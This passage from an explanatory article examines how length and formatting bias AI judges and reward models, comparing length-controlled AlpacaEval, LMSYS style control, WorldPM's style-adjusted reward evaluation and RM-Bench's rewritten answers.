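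To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the two models. The middle term represents the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is the weight the judge seems to give length. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline.

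The length-controlled win rate is the regression's predicted win rate with the length term set to zero, averaged over all the instructions. If a model's strength is 0.2 below the baseline's, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the total without the instruction term is $-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.76 = 0.41$, which gives a 60% chance of winning. Removing the length term as well leaves $-0.2$, which gives a 45% chance.

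With this control, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed instructions. The correlation between the ranking of 38 models and their Chatbot Arena ranking also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for a real improvement is only moderate ($p = 0.07$).

Chatbot Arena's users also tend to prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with those users' unadjusted votes. The closer match after controlling for length therefore suggests that the AI judge gave length more weight than people do, not that length is irrelevant to people.

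A developer can also exploit the length correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the many losses to shortness, so the win rate was 25.9% with length control, compared with 3.7% without it. Penalising large values of the length coefficient $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

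### Adding lists, headers and bold text

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to people's votes on Chatbot Arena and added three kinds of formatting as variables. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalised the result. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens than when they have 520 and 500.

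| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means giving each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival has about a 56% chance of beating it. For a one-standard-deviation lead in lists, the chance is about 51%.

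On Chatbot Arena, the weight on lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was an association with longer answers. Forum voters may differ, but this result makes it more plausible that some of the correlation between markup and votes on Stack Exchange also comes from length.

With the control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the rankings and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the method to sentiment and emojis.

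### From chatbots to reward models

The *WorldPM* team adapted this method to judge reward models. For each test pair, they take the difference $D$ between the two rewards and add the four style differences $Z$, each with its own weight:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta_1 Z_{\text{length}} + \beta_2 Z_{\text{lists}} + \beta_3 Z_{\text{headers}} + \beta_4 Z_{\text{bold}}$$

$R$ then replaces the ordinary difference in reward, so $\sigma(R)$ is the predicted probability that the first answer is the preferred one.

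This example uses an invented pair and the weights from Chatbot Arena. The normalised differences assume a standard deviation of 0.25 for length and 0.5 for the other features.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | Normalised difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 | 100 | 2 | 0.249 | 0.498 |
| List items | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
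| Bold phrases | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 |

The style contributions add up to 0.58. Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.0, so $D = -0.8$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Without the style terms, $R$ is $-0.40$ and A has a 40% chance of being preferred. With them, $R$ is 0.18 and the chance is 54%. If the person who judged this pair chose A, adding the style terms corrects the reward model's wrong prediction.

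"Controlling for style" means nearly opposite things in the two methods. Dubois and colleagues estimate the effect of length and remove it from the score, whereas the *WorldPM* team estimate the effect of style and leave it in. They reason that if every reward model gets the best possible help from style, any remaining differences between the models must come from something else.

### Fitting the weights on the test pairs

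The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have to be fitted to labelled pairs. Dubois and colleagues used cross-validation, which checks a fit on data held back from it. *WorldPM* describes choosing the weights that minimise the loss over the evaluated pairs and mentions no separate set for fitting, so the weights appear to have been fitted on the test pairs.

The controlled loss can never be higher than the uncontrolled loss, because the regression could always set the four style weights to zero. The uncontrolled version also fits $\alpha$, so the comparison is fair. Accuracy usually improves too, but this isn't mathematically guaranteed.

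Simple overfitting is a minor problem on large test sets. Fitting four useless features to $n$ pairs lowers the average loss on those pairs by roughly $4/(2n)$, which is 0.0002 for 10,000 pairs but 0.016 for 129.

The bigger problem is that the style terms can predict the right answers on their own. If a reward model scores answers at random on a test where the shorter answer is right 70% of the time, the regression learns a negative weight for length, and the controlled accuracy rises from 50% to about 70%.

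This could matter on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test that the *WorldPM* team used. GPT-4o answered the test's questions and then produced versions of its answers with factual errors. In the chat part, the wrong answers average 489 tokens and the correct ones 423, so length partly predicts which answer is correct. A high controlled score there could come from the reward model itself or from the style terms. Scoring the style terms alone would distinguish the two, but the *WorldPM* team don't report that score.

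### What the control revealed as training grew

*WorldPM* examines why accuracy on tests of subjective preference stopped improving as the models were trained on more votes. The labels for these tests came from ordinary Chatbot Arena users, GPT-4, and the trained annotators of the HelpSteer2 dataset.

On the Arena and GPT-4 labels, the gap between controlled and uncontrolled results widened with more training and with larger models, but on HelpSteer2 it hardly changed. The gap probably grew because the reward models came to rely less on style while the labels still favoured it, so adding the style terms reduced the loss more. Fitting on the test pairs guarantees that control won't raise the loss, but it doesn't explain the growth, since the pairs and the number of weights stayed the same.

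Tests built around deceptive answers support this, because the gap on those tests stayed level or narrowed with training. A model that stops favouring long answers will agree less with people who like them, but it will also choose long wrong answers less often, so the same change would produce both patterns.

The team credits careful annotation for the stable HelpSteer2 results. Another possible reason is that the annotators rated verbosity and complexity separately from helpfulness. The control changed the results for those two ratings considerably, so length still mattered to the annotators, but they could record it there instead of in the helpfulness rating.

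Style doesn't fully explain the results. With style controlled, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on two of the three sources and slightly worse on the third, the GPT-4 labels. More training still didn't improve performance on the subjective tests, which the team leave as an open question.

Some of the labels are also wrong. In one Arena pair, a user asks for a proof or disproof that if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, then $a + c$ divides $b + d$. The user preferred a false proof to an answer with a correct counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The vote-trained model gave the false proof −1.84 and the correct answer 0.76, which counts as an error on this test. The correct answer is also longer and has bold headings, so a model that scored only style would have made the same choice.

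### Choosing the best of 256 answers

A best-of-$n$ test is closer to policy training than a test on fixed pairs, because the reward model chooses among one language model's own answers. *WorldPM* used the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write 256 answers to each question in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks with an AI judge. Reward models saved at different stages of training then each picked the answer they scored highest.

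The reward models chose shorter answers as they trained on more votes, and the 72B model chose shorter answers than the 7B model. In the 2023 PPO result on Stack Exchange, by contrast, the policy's answers got longer until they hit the length limit.

If rewards and lengths are roughly normally distributed, a length correlation of 0.55 among the 256 answers, as in the 2023 Stack model, would make the chosen answer about 1.6 standard deviations longer than average. A correlation of 0.2 would make it only about 0.6 standard deviations longer. As with a falling phi, shorter choices don't necessarily mean that the reward models added less reward for each extra word, though a developer who chooses answers this way gets shorter ones in either case.

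The two benchmarks judged these choices differently:

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge must do | Pick the best output "from a human perspective" after a brief explanation | Write its own answer first, then compare helpfulness, relevance and concision |
| Scores without style control | Closely followed answer length | Trend much the same as with control |
| 72B against 7B | Clearly different only with control | 72B clearly better either way |
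| Training pairs at the 72B model's best score | 0.6 million | About 10 million |

Someone relying on uncontrolled AlpacaEval might conclude that nearly all the vote data was useless or harmful, while someone using Arena-Hard would keep training much longer. *WorldPM* attributes the difference to the judges' instructions. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also use different questions. Having the same judge score the same answers under each set of instructions would test the explanation directly.

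### Does a vote-trained start still help after control?

Like Askell and colleagues, the *WorldPM* team also used votes as a first stage before training on smaller, more carefully labelled data. They fine-tuned 7B reward models on the roughly 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2, starting either from the ordinary language model or from the one already trained on Stack Exchange votes. These are the accuracies on four tests:

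| Test | Uncontrolled: ordinary start | Uncontrolled: vote-trained start | Controlled: ordinary start | Controlled: vote-trained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 51.9% | 65.1% | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 62.5% | 74.9% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| OffsetBias | 63.8% | 82.4% | 78.9% | 86.6% |
| RM-Bench, maths | 69.1% | 74.1% | 70.7% | 76.0% |

The first three tests contain answers that look good but are wrong, off-topic or incomplete. On RM-Bench chat, starting from the vote-trained model raised accuracy by 13.2 points without style control, but by only 3.9 points when both models had help from the style terms, a reduction of about 70%. Most of the uncontrolled gain therefore seems to come from the model being less easily misled by style, and there is little sign that it got better at spotting factual errors.

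The chat part has only 129 questions, so the gains amount to about 17 and 5 questions, and a gain of 5 could easily be chance. But the other two deceptive tests show the same pattern, and on OffsetBias a gain of nearly 8 points remained under the control. On the maths questions, the gain was about 5 points with or without the control, so the model appears to have learned something about correct mathematics from the votes.

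The model trained only on HelpSteer2 was close to guessing on RM-Bench chat, and training on votes first helped. HelpSteer2's small size isn't the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with RLHFlow, a collection of about 800,000 preferences. With RLHFlow, starting from the vote-trained model raised uncontrolled accuracy from 57.0% to 66.7%, while controlled accuracy barely moved, from 82.2% to 82.6%. These results don't fit the simple idea that forum votes make reward models favour length and paid annotation cures it.

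The benefit also depends on model size. For the 72B model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, training on votes beforehand lowered uncontrolled accuracy on RM-Bench chat from 77.5% to 76.0% and raised controlled accuracy from 81.0% to 82.2%. The large model was already much more accurate than the small one when style was misleading, so it had less to gain from the votes.

Starting from a vote-trained model also helped the fine-tuned 7B reward models choose better answers from sets of 64, according to AI judges. For the models fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 40.0 to 42.1 and the style-controlled Arena-Hard score from 65.1 to 70.2. These gains were about as large as those measured without the controls, so they probably don't come from choosing longer answers.

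### Rewriting answers instead of adjusting scores

Rewriting answers lets researchers observe the effect of changing their length, which a regression can only estimate. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o turn every correct and incorrect answer in RM-Bench into three versions: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown. They then compared each correct version with each incorrect one.

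| Comparison | Accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| The correct answer has the more elaborate style | 89.0% |
| Both have the same style | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 46.6% |

The best reward model overall among the nearly 40 tested did worse than chance when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A high score on these pairs doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that scores short answers higher would also do well on them. SOLAR-10.7B scored 69.4% on these pairs but only 57.5% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style.

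Liu and colleagues also tested four reward models built on the same base model, each trained on about 60,000 pairs from a different source. The one trained on Stack Exchange votes averaged 56.9% over all the comparisons, compared with 60.1% for the one trained on Anthropic's data and 52.2% for the one trained on older Chatbot Arena votes. They don't split these averages by style, so we can't tell from them whether the Stack Exchange model was unusually easy to mislead.

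*WorldPM* left out the rewritten versions and used only the original answers, with its own regression. Using the rewritten versions would have avoided fitting weights on the test labels.

Even rewriting doesn't isolate length. The short chat answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones more than 350, so a summary must leave a lot out. If a reward model scores the detailed version higher, the difference could come from the extra words or the extra information. Removing Markdown while keeping the wording is a cleaner test because it changes only the formatting.

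### Should an evaluation remove length at all?

Those who want to remove the effect of length argue that a judge or reward model that gives points for extra words will reward padding, and that its score will stop measuring quality as soon as developers optimise for it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* supports this by showing that a one-line instruction to write more raised a model's win rate. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports more broadly that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, though that alone doesn't show that length is to blame.

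The objection to holding length constant is that longer answers are often better. The *WorldPM* team and Zhao and colleagues both allow for this, and LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. When it does, controlling for length removes credit the longer answer deserves.

Two hypothetical cases show why we can't determine this from the usual data. In both, the judge prefers the answer that is 200 words longer 65% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.6.

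- **Padding.** The two answers contain the same facts, and the judge gives 0.3 points for every extra 100 words. The longer answer is no better. A length-controlled win rate of 50% is correct.
- **Effort.** The author of the longer answer did more research, and every extra 100 words contains one more useful fact. The judge gives 0.3 points for each fact and nothing for length. The longer answer really is better, and 65% is correct.

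A regression that uses only the lengths and verdicts gives the same result in both cases, with a weight of 0.3 per 100 words and a controlled win rate of 50%. That win rate is correct when the extra length is padding but wrong when it reflects effort. Adding more pairs of the same kind won't help, because words and facts always increase together in them. In practice, words and facts are only partly correlated, so controlling for length will usually remove some padding and some real quality.

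To tell these cases apart, researchers would need an experiment that varies length and information separately. They could start from one short answer and write two more versions, one with more words but no new facts and another with more facts but no more words. They would then show randomly chosen readers different versions without votes or author names, and have a vote-trained reward model score the same texts.

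| Change to the answer | If the model uses length as a shortcut | If length stands for information |
|---|---|---|
| More words, same facts | Score rises | Score stays level or falls |
| More facts, same number of words | Score hardly changes | Score rises |

The readers' choices matter as much as the model's scores. If readers also preferred the padded version, perhaps because the extra words made it easier to follow, a model that scored it slightly higher would be reflecting their preference correctly. Only the increase in score beyond what readers' preference justifies is worth removing.

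Parts of this experiment have been done. Hu and colleagues showed that people and GPT-4 prefer detailed answers but dislike repeated text, and Kim and colleagues varied length and content separately to train and test reward models. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting. None of this work tests a reward model trained only on forum votes, so it is unclear how much of such a model's preference for long answers a control should remove.
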